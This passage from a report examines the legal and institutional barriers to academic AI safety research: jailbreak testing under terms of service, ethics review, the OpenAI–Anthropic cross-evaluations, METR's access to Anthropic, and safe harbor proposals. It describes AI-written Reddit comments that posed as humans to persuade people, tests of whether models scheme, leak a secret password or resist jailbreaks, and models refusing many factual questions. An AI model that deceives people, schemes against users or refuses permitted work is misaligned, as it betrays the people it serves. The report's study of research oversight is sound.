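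The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another student in the group submitted poor-quality changes that maintainers took for a new experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, demanded that the university identify all the flawed code, have the paper withdrawn, and ensure that an IRB reviewed any such experiments in advance. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and the researchers apologized and withdrew the paper that month. Linux developers had to recheck more than 400 contributions from the university, most of which were sound.

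No one is known to have threatened a lawsuit. The maintainers had power over the university because they could refuse its code, much as an AI company can close a laboratory's accounts. The IRB's decision did not protect the researchers from such a refusal.

The Minnesota study was about computer security, but an AI safety team could make the same mistake if it sent code sabotaged by an AI agent to unsuspecting volunteers to test whether programmers would notice. The team could instead recruit programmers to review a mixture of sound and flawed code, and explain the purpose afterwards. These participants might be more alert than usual, which would make the test less realistic.

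### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how persuasive AI could be outside a laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, then tailored the argument to that person. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments.

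A faculty ethics committee considered the project in April 2024 and, according to the university, warned that it would be exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum. They argued that the test would be realistic only if people did not know about it.

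The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to block publication, and made the matter public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher but initially declined to stop the paper, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The university soon said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

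A draft summary, already public, reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Without a published paper, other researchers could not properly check that result.

Reddit's demands came during a public outcry, so outsiders cannot tell which did more to stop the paper. The case is also a poor example of a chilling effect on good research. Like many jailbreak studies, the experiment breached a company's terms, but it also deceived members of the public about personal subjects. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting there. That method avoids the deception but cannot show how people respond when they don't know a test is under way.

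### What conferences ask authors

A conference can reject a study on ethical grounds even if no university committee has reviewed it. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026) traced the development of conference ethics review through 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its 2013 call, in a single sentence. In 2022, USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium set up ethics committees to examine papers that reviewers had flagged. These committees can question authors and make recommendations, but the program chairs decide. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux experiment when explaining why ethics had become more important, though one thought it had only accelerated an existing trend.

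In 2025 USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper. According to Hantke and colleagues, the rule surprised many authors, and the conference rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. These rejections did not necessarily stop any research, since authors could add a section and submit elsewhere. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that for 2026 the conference requires authors to analyze the ethics of their work for each group with a stake in it.

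These rules include legal considerations partly through the Menlo Report, which three of the four conferences cited in their 2025 calls. One of the report's four principles is respect for law and the public interest. Xiao and colleagues explain that, under the report, researchers don't need to be legal experts but should make a diligent effort to keep their studies fully legal.

Machine-learning conferences, where academics publish much of their AI safety work, can ask about terms of use more directly. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors whether they had "properly respected" the licenses and terms of use of the data, code and models in their papers. A researcher who had jailbroken a commercial chatbot against its terms would have trouble answering yes. Authors could answer no and explain, but NeurIPS published the checklist with the paper, so the company's lawyers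 could read the answer.

According to *Above the Parapets*, Park and Thomas recommend that conferences adopt explicit policies that separate law from ethics, and stop enforcing any jurisdiction's law. Pisaniello and colleagues add that publication venues should support legally risky research in their policies. Reviewers are rarely lawyers and may live in countries whose laws differ from the author's, so they are better placed to judge who a jailbreak study could hurt than whether a company's contract is enforceable.

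Separating the two would not remove every legal question. Data protection law exists to protect people in a dataset, and a conference that published illegal images or stolen personal information could face legal trouble. A conference could still reject such material because it harms people, while accepting a careful study that breached a company's ban on safety testing. University counsel might then approve such a study more readily, because a breach of terms would no longer threaten its publication.

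### Whether review should be stricter

The case for stricter review is that studies can harm people who never agreed to take part. Encore, a 2015 study of internet censorship, secretly made people's browsers try to reach blocked websites. A participant in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* said that an IRB had seen no problem, although some of those people lived under governments that might punish such visits severely. AI experiments can create similar dangers on a large scale, because one team can run thousands of conversations at once. A scandal can also make platforms less willing to cooperate with careful researchers.

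Critics argue that ethics review is already too burdensome. Schrag (2011) collected complaints from several fields about delays and restrictions out of proportion to the risks. A researcher in the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues said that waiting three months for an IRB's reply was common. An AI company may replace the model under study in that time. Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed also warned that too many rules would encourage researchers to merely comply, for example by having a language model write the ethics section.

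The Minnesota and Zurich cases only weakly support demands for more review, since a committee had considered each study. A longer form would not have given the IRB authority over the Linux experiment or made the Zurich committee's advice enforceable. However, a binding decision by people who understood online communities might have prevented the Reddit experiment.

Conference review happens after a study is finished, which is too late to prevent harm during it. Hantke and colleagues describe two earlier proposals, which are to register studies before they begin and to have federated boards review them at an early stage. A board with AI expertise could have told the Zurich team to recruit volunteers. It could also quickly tell researchers planning an ordinary jailbreak study that they don't need approval.

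## What industry researchers can do that academics cannot

An AI company can let its own staff, or outsiders it chooses, run tests that its terms forbid everyone else to run. This permission removes most of the legal risk that an academic faces, because contract and hacking claims both depend on the company not having allowed the test. Permission does not help with laws that apply regardless of the company's consent, such as the ban on possessing child abuse images. Permission also tends to come with limits on what the tester can publish.

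### Four positions compared

The student who wants to know whether an image generator will depict violence against real politicians has an ordinary account and no permission to test it. An employee on the company's safety team can run the same test as part of the job, and may also be able to switch off the filter that screens requests and look up how many real users have tried the same thing. An outside evaluator under contract can do whatever the contract allows, and a government institute usually relies on an agreement with the company.

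| Position | Source of authorization | Depth of access | Protection against lawsuits | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | The employer | Potentially the model's weights, training data and user logs, depending on the job | Strong for assigned work, weak for leaks | The employer decides |
| Contracted evaluator | A contract with the company | From an API with relaxed filters to nearly what employees see | Good within the contract's limits | From full company approval to redaction only |
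| Government institute | Usually a voluntary agreement | Often includes models before release | Strong, since suing a government is difficult | The institute, within any confidentiality terms |
| Academic with an ordinary account | The terms of service | The public product or API | Only what the company has promised | The researcher, unless the university or company objects |

The row on government institutes is the least certain, because the companies and institutes have kept many of the terms private. In August 2024, the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also works with developers. A company that dislikes an institute's findings has little prospect of suing, but it may be able to withhold its next model, which gives the institute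 a reason to stay on good terms with it.

An employer's permission covers only its own products. The Google DeepMind employees who extracted training data from ChatGPT were outsiders to OpenAI, like their university co-authors. But the DeepMind employees had a large company's lawyers to support them, which may help explain why researchers who have worked in both settings told Park and Thomas that they felt safer in industry.

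### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other the permission for safety testing that academics lack. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

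Both companies relaxed some "model-external safeguards," filters outside the model that screen its inputs or outputs. If a filter blocks a dangerous request, the tester learns that the filter works but not how the model would have answered. OpenAI says relaxing such filters is common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas: whether a model obeys its developer's instructions over a user's, how well it resists jailbreaks, how often it invents facts, and whether it schemes against the people using it. In one test, the model received a secret password and the tester tried to trick it into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the factual questions. In Anthropic's tests, Techzine (2025) reported, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1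 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests about making drugs and biological weapons.

A university team could have done part of this work. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API that anyone can pay to use, and the team could have written its own password test. But it would not have had permission to attempt jailbreaks, and the filters would have stayed on. It might also have lost its account for repeatedly asking about biological weapons.

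The team would also have had no model to offer in exchange. Each company let a rival test its models, and in return it could test the rival's models and benefited from tests it had not thought of. Each could also embarrass the other, which presumably made it easier for both to accept publication. A laboratory with no model of its own can offer a company only free testing, and the company risks bad publicity by accepting.

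Even so, a partner can lose its access. According to Techzine, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exercise. OpenAI could carry on with its own models, but a doctoral student who lost access might have to start a new thesis.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has obtained deeper access to a leading developer than any academic is known to have had. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would show the information to outsiders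 who could publish their evidence and conclusions.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It withheld a few kinds of information, including customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of its models. Anthropic said it withheld the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and such details would be damaging if leaked but are rarely relevant to risk.

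Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. At the middle level, they can publish without approval. Anthropic can still remove certain categories of information, but the evaluators can say publicly whether they think the removals were justified. METR is at the highest level, which has the same publication rights but gives access close to an employee's. Anthropic therefore cannot veto METR's findings. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself decides which information falls into the categories it can remove.

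METR published work under both older and newer arrangements that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but according to 春夏冬 they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Having seen the unredacted report, they also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than public information suggested. A university team working only from public information could not have learned this.

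The restrictions mattered much more on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which seems broader than the set categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

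A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the missing material. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish operations, replied on December 4, refusing to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Academics know much less about the model, but they can usually show readers everything they did.

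METR also accepts restrictions on itself. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot study with several companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with developers affected the study's design. For example, METR offered the companies a "silent exit" from the study. It also removed some supporting details from the report at their request, without marking every removal. An academic who depends on a company's goodwill would face the same pressure, probably with less reputation to bargain with.

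Few academics could accept the terms on which METR gets access. Only a small team bound by an enforceable contract gets it, and METR must keep that team's work separate from its other staff. But a doctoral student has to discuss the work with a supervisor and defend it before examiners. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess, which could exclude laboratories that rely on company grants. METR and Anthropic have discussed having METR pay for part of the work, which most university laboratories could not afford.

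### Why company lawyers also restrict research

University counsel worry that a company will sue over a study, but the company's own lawyers worry that its research will help other people sue it. If a safety team finds that the company's chatbot encourages self-harm, the company can fix the problem, but a grieving family's lawyers may later obtain the report and argue that the company knew. Ignorance is not a reliable defense, and a company that finds and repairs a flaw may look better in court than one that never checked. Even so, the company's lawyers may prefer that researchers put less in writing or not study the question at all.

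The best-documented example comes from Meta's social media and virtual reality products, not from AI safety. In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers made disclosures to Congress and two federal regulators. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), a statement by the group representing them, alleges that Meta deleted or altered research showing that children, some aged 10 or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports the allegation that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research.

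Some of the allegations concern research that was never done. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes one whistleblower as saying that the harms young people experienced in virtual reality went "un-researched." Researchers were reportedly told not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to mention dieting or body image. If these accounts are right, lawyers inside Meta affected research in the same ways that academics describe, including abandoned topics, milder questions and missing results.

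Meta spokesperson Dani Lever rejected the allegations, saying that the whistleblowers had "stitched together" documents to fit a "predetermined and false narrative." Sattizahn (2025), one of two former Meta researchers who testified, called this baseless in written answers to the Senate and cited thousands of pages of documents and sworn declarations from all six researchers.

A court has examined related evidence, though not the claims about virtual reality. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta gave the District four internal documents, then demanded them back, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams refused Meta's demand in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025. The documents, written between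 November 2022 and July 2023, record researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers. Two concern advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of the risk in pending lawsuits.

Confidentiality does not protect legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that this exception applied, but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

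Courts divided over the question in 2026. In January, Williams declined to reconsider the order (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*), and on July 16 the District's appeals court let it stand. The appeals court found no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, so the court did not necessarily agree with Williams. Also in January, a federal judge in California ruled that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May, a federal magistrate judge likewise protected messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck, though Meta had to hand over the deck's original version (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims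 in social media MDL*).

The courts disagree about whether outsiders may read the lawyers' advice. On the separate question of whether lawyers influence research, the documents are stronger evidence than most interviews, because researchers wrote them at the time and Meta did not dispute their accuracy before Williams. Such caution is also an ordinary part of a company lawyer's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta, cites a professional guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

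AI developers face lawsuits too, over copied text and images and over harm to users, so their lawyers have similar reasons to be careful. No comparable documents from an AI developer's safety team are public, so it would be wrong to assume that AI companies edit safety research as Meta's lawyers allegedly did. But any company that studies harm from a product it already sells has the same incentive.

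An employee's paper also needs the employer's approval, which the employer can refuse for commercial as well as legal reasons. Strauss and co-authors, whose study of published papers is the most direct comparison of companies and universities, found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind. The study cites journalists who suggested that the company might be holding back papers to protect its competitive position.

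### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team used an AI model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. For most of the analysis, it divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company employing two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

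Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies 1,527. But the company papers received about 120,000 citations from other researchers, and the university papers about 79,000. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release, while the universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias.

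Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people are using a product. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones matched. For six of their eight topics, the next table gives the number of matching papers from each group and the share of that group's generative AI papers they make up.

| Topic | Universities | Companies |
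|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies published research on false statements by AI models at twice the universities' rate, even though people have sued over such statements. This suggests that company lawyers don't keep researchers away from every subject that could help a plaintiff. A likely reason for the higher rate is that customers want accurate answers, so research on errors also improves the product. Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, which could reflect legal caution or simply a lack of commercial interest.

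Hardly anyone in either group published on copyright, the subject of the disputes over Midjourney's film images and ChatGPT's copies of newspaper articles. The search found three papers from one group and two from the other, so a slightly different list of terms could reverse the comparison. It could easily have missed relevant work, because its terms included "copyright law" and "data attribution" but not "memorization," researchers' usual term for a model repeating its training data. If few such papers exist, academics might have avoided the subject because they were afraid of the companies, and the companies because they were afraid of creating evidence.

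The search may also have included papers that had little to do with safety. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 38 percent of the misinformation papers counted as safety and reliability research under the study's classification. Some of the rest probably used AI to help doctors or detect spam. The study covers six leading American universities, whose researchers may have better legal support and more company contacts than most academics.

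Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of topics to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasizes catastrophic risks from the models themselves. They did not test these explanations against others or measure legal caution. Like any count of finished papers, theirs leaves out the studies that lawyers rejected.

The comparison is also a poor test because companies face legal risk too, though of a different kind. Suppose that fear of a lawsuit by a developer halves the number of academic studies on copied images, while fear of creating evidence halves the number of company studies. The ratio would stay the same, and someone who looked only at that would conclude that the law had no effect.

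### Other reasons for the difference

Lack of money is an obvious alternative to legal risk as an explanation, and the survey by Bo and colleagues supports it for studies with human participants. It can explain why a university does not hire hundreds of red teamers, but it is much less convincing for studies that only query a model. The queries that extracted training data from ChatGPT, for example, cost very little. If such studies are missing, the cost of the queries is probably not the reason, although salaries and a student's time cost far more.

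Computing power matters most for research that trains or modifies large models. Prompts sent to a commercial chatbot run on the developer's computers, so a shortage of university hardware should not prevent academics from testing jailbreaks. The shortage could even push them toward such tests, because these are among the few experiments on the most advanced models that a small laboratory can afford. If so, the large number of published jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that academics feel legally safe.

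Access to information is harder to separate from legal caution. Companies can read logs of users' prompts and their models' responses, and they keep records of failures. Academics would still lack this data even if companies promised not to sue them. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep it private partly because it could expose them to lawsuits. If so, the law does limit academic research on deployed systems, but through the companies' caution, so universities would not gain access by becoming less cautious themselves.

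An AI company's employee can spend months on a test whose results only colleagues will read, while a doctoral student needs publications. Academics also have career reasons to avoid annoying AI companies. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, so a student who criticizes a company may later want a job there. A student who holds back for that reason would behave exactly like one who fears a lawsuit.

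Concern about misuse can lead researchers to the same choices as legal advice, such as withholding the prompts that worked, but the two motives should have different effects on which models they test. Legal caution favors downloadable models. Fear of helping criminals should make researchers more hesitant to publish attacks on those models, because a developer can fix its own chatbot but not the copies people have already downloaded. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed heavy use of Meta's Llama models. This suggests that concern about misuse was not the main influence on which models researchers tested, though it is only weak evidence of legal caution.

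The table sets out evidence that could separate each explanation from legal caution.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Money | New grants increase the missing studies, even if the terms of service stay the same |
| Computing power | Universities with large computer clusters do the studies that others do not |
| Access to information | Academics who receive logs or model weights start the studies, while those who receive only a promise not to sue do not |
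| Career incentives | Interest rises when conferences or employers reward the work, and secure professors do more of it than students |
| Concern about misuse | Researchers avoid dangerous topics on every model, including ones with permissive licenses |
| Legal caution | Studies increase when a company permits them, without any new money, data or computing power |

Even these tests don't fully separate the possible explanations. Professors with secure jobs may do riskier work both because they worry less about their careers and because their universities are more likely to defend them. Companies that welcome outside testing often also supply free credits or technical help, so a rise in research may be due as much to that help as to the permission.

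A comparison between companies could avoid some of these problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer promises not to punish good-faith testing and offers nothing else, while a rival keeps its old terms. Over the next year, academic studies of the first developer's models rise from 20 to 34, and studies of the rival's models rise from 20 to 26. Growing funds and interest should affect both, so the estimated effect of the promise is

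(34 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 8 studies.

Without the promise, teams might have done some of those eight studies on the rival's models, in which case the promise moved research instead of adding to it. To find out, someone would need to establish what the teams had planned before the promise, ideally from written proposals instead of memory. University laboratories could keep such records with little effort by noting each idea they reject and why. A company could do the same, but its lawyers might object to a written list of safety questions it had decided not to investigate.

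## What changed when researchers were given protection

If legal risk keeps academics from testing AI systems, they should do more studies, or different ones, when that risk falls. Several companies and governments have offered some protection since 2024, but nobody seems to have published a count of the AI safety studies that followed.

Even a count of studies would be hard to interpret. OpenAI widened its legal promise to researchers in late January 2024 and released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, that May. If academics then tested OpenAI's models more often, the cause could be the promise, the new model, or growing funding and interest. Companies also tend to offer protection when researchers are already demanding it, so the number of studies may have been rising beforehand. The promise also could only have affected the plans of researchers who had heard of it.

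The best count of affected studies comes from a survey of researchers about X, a social media platform that became less welcoming to them in 2023. That year X ended free access to its data, began charging $42,000 a month or more for large-scale access, and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people who study online platforms, ran the survey that September. Reuters reported that respondents described 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, and that most respondents feared a lawsuit. But the price rise and the lawsuit came in the same year, so some teams may have stopped because they couldn't afford the data rather than because they feared a lawsuit.

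### The two safe harbors proposed in 2024

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

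The second, a technical safe harbor, was a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, even if their findings might hurt the company. Researchers could appeal a suspension, and the company would restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

Both promises would cover tests for any behavior that a usage policy forbids, including the student's requests for violent pictures of politicians. In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. The company would not make the final decision on whether they had acted in good faith.

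The legal promise doesn't require anyone to approve researchers in advance, because it depends on what they do. Protecting accounts is harder, because when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the company may have to decide whether to block them before it knows why they asked. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities, non-profits or government bodies decide who counts as a researcher. The National AI Research Resource, an American program that gives academics computing power and data, could help choose these partners. Each partner would have its own API keys from the company and would be responsible for any misuse of them.

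A university might not want that responsibility. If one student's misuse could end every laboratory's access, its lawyers would have a reason to review jailbreak studies that researchers now publish without any university office seeing them.

Longpre and colleagues also outlined a system in which researchers would register a study before starting it. They would give the company their names, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the company's software later flagged the account, company staff would check whether the institution was recognized, whether the requests matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. Ideally, an independent reviewer would decide any appeal within about 30 days. The register would also record studies that researchers planned and then dropped, which is the evidence most lacking now.

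A company can give up only its own legal claims against researchers. Prosecutors could still bring charges, a film studio could sue over copied images, and a politician could sue for defamation. Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for American law and recommended that governments add protection for tests that might produce illegal material.

How much the legal promise helps depends on who is likely to object. In the earlier example, counsel put the chance of a legal threat over the image-generator study at 2 percent and the cost at $2 million, which made the expected cost $40,000. Suppose that 1.5 of those 2 percentage points come from the developer and the rest from other people, and that a safe harbor removes nine tenths of the developer's part. The expected cost becomes

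(0.15% + 0.5%) × $2,000,000 = $13,000.

That is less than the $20,000 the study is worth to the university, so counsel should approve the study. But if the developer accounts for only 0.5 of the 2 points, the same promise leaves an expected cost of $31,000, and counsel should still refuse.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. They pointed out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already had voluntary promises from companies, established customs for reporting flaws, and the Justice Department's charging policy. The signatures show that many people in the field wanted protection, but not how many would have done different research with it, since signing a letter takes little effort and some signers were already testing commercial models.

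### Whether attackers would claim the protection

Longpre and colleagues say the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone caught extracting dangerous instructions from a model could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify, and the company could still ban or sue them.

This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for accounts, because an attacker may have the instructions long before anyone reviews the evidence. Registration would reduce the problem, but a malicious student can have a genuine university address.

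*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the US Congress by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), argues that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That is too strong, since a published jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves. The longer paper is more careful and calls for more empirical study of the trade-off.

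Researchers already publish many jailbreaks, but Klyman and colleagues say that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they test. Without protection, they say, thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They give no figures, but if they are right, studies by people who have never worked with a company or taken its money should increase the most after that company adopts a safe harbor.

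### What AI developers have adopted

OpenAI made the most direct concession by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply. A university lawyer estimating the risk of a jailbreak study would have had the same difficulty working out what was protected.

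It is also unclear whether the promise still applies, because the current disclosure policy of OpenAI does not repeat it.

Other developers were slower to act. Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that some companies supported protecting researchers, but many of their legal teams were averse to risk. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them. If so, companies' lawyers were reluctant to make the promise that universities' lawyers were waiting for, and the caution of both groups was holding back the same research.

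Developers have been more willing to invite researchers they choose. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside red teamers and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also pays researchers who find ways around its models' biology safeguards, but accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an academic who joined might be paid for a finding and be unable to publish it.

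In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also expects testers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. That rule suits security research, where one successful break-in is enough proof, but a safety researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice may need thousands of attempts.

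Some evidence suggests that outsiders respond to invitations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 flaws between its launch in April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. But the program offered money as well as permission, so the figure cannot show what permission alone would have achieved. It also counts only security flaws, few of which would interest someone studying bias or self-harm.

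### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other organizations. On January 20, it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of legal protections that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and Cohen thought companies should act in the meantime.

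HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers tests for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome," which is broad enough to include bias and bad medical advice. Researchers must design their tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. The table compares the statement with the 2024 proposal.

| Issue | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's statement |
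|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the company | Rules them out for good-faith research | Rules them out for good-faith research |
| Terms of service | Waives those that forbid the research | Waives those that interfere with it, "on a limited basis" |
| Account suspensions | Promises reasonable efforts to avoid them, and appeals | Makes no specific promise |
| Reporting | Requires prompt reports and usually 90 days' confidentiality | Covers research reported to the company while the program is active |
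| Copying the model | Does not mention it | May exclude copying to create a competing product |
| Lawsuits by others | Company confirms the researcher's good faith | Company does so if asked, as far as it has the information |

The gap in protection against account suspensions matters most to academics, because losing an account was the main fear Longpre and colleagues described. A company that waives its terms should not close an account for breaching them, but some terms, including OpenAI's, let the company close an account without a breach.

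The statement does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne advises its customers not to decide this alone and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Those principles would address the complaint about Meta's and Anthropic's "sole discretion," but researchers would be safer if the statement itself included them.

Some useful studies do not fit the definition well. For example, testing whether an image generator copies film stills mainly protects film studios, which may not use the generator. A team that trains an imitation of a model should meet the definition more easily, provided it does not turn the imitation into a competing product.

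A company can authorize tests only of systems it owns or controls. If a HackerOne customer such as General Motors, Goldman Sachs or Lufthansa put a chatbot on its website that ran on another developer's model, it could not give researchers permission to attack that model. Adopting the safe harbor also does not expand the list of systems a company has opened for testing.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version, which lets them display a badge. HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter, and OpenAI runs its bounties through a competitor, Bugcrowd. Neither AI company commented to CyberScoop at the time. No leading AI developer appears to have announced since then that it has adopted the AI safe harbor, so its effect on research into the most widely used models is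 still unknown.

Two policy reports have also recommended safe harbors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports one for outside evaluators, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one that protects only people who can show they followed set rules. The second report notes that developers need not wait for legislation, because they could use their own websites to publish permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

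### Access to data and models in the European Union

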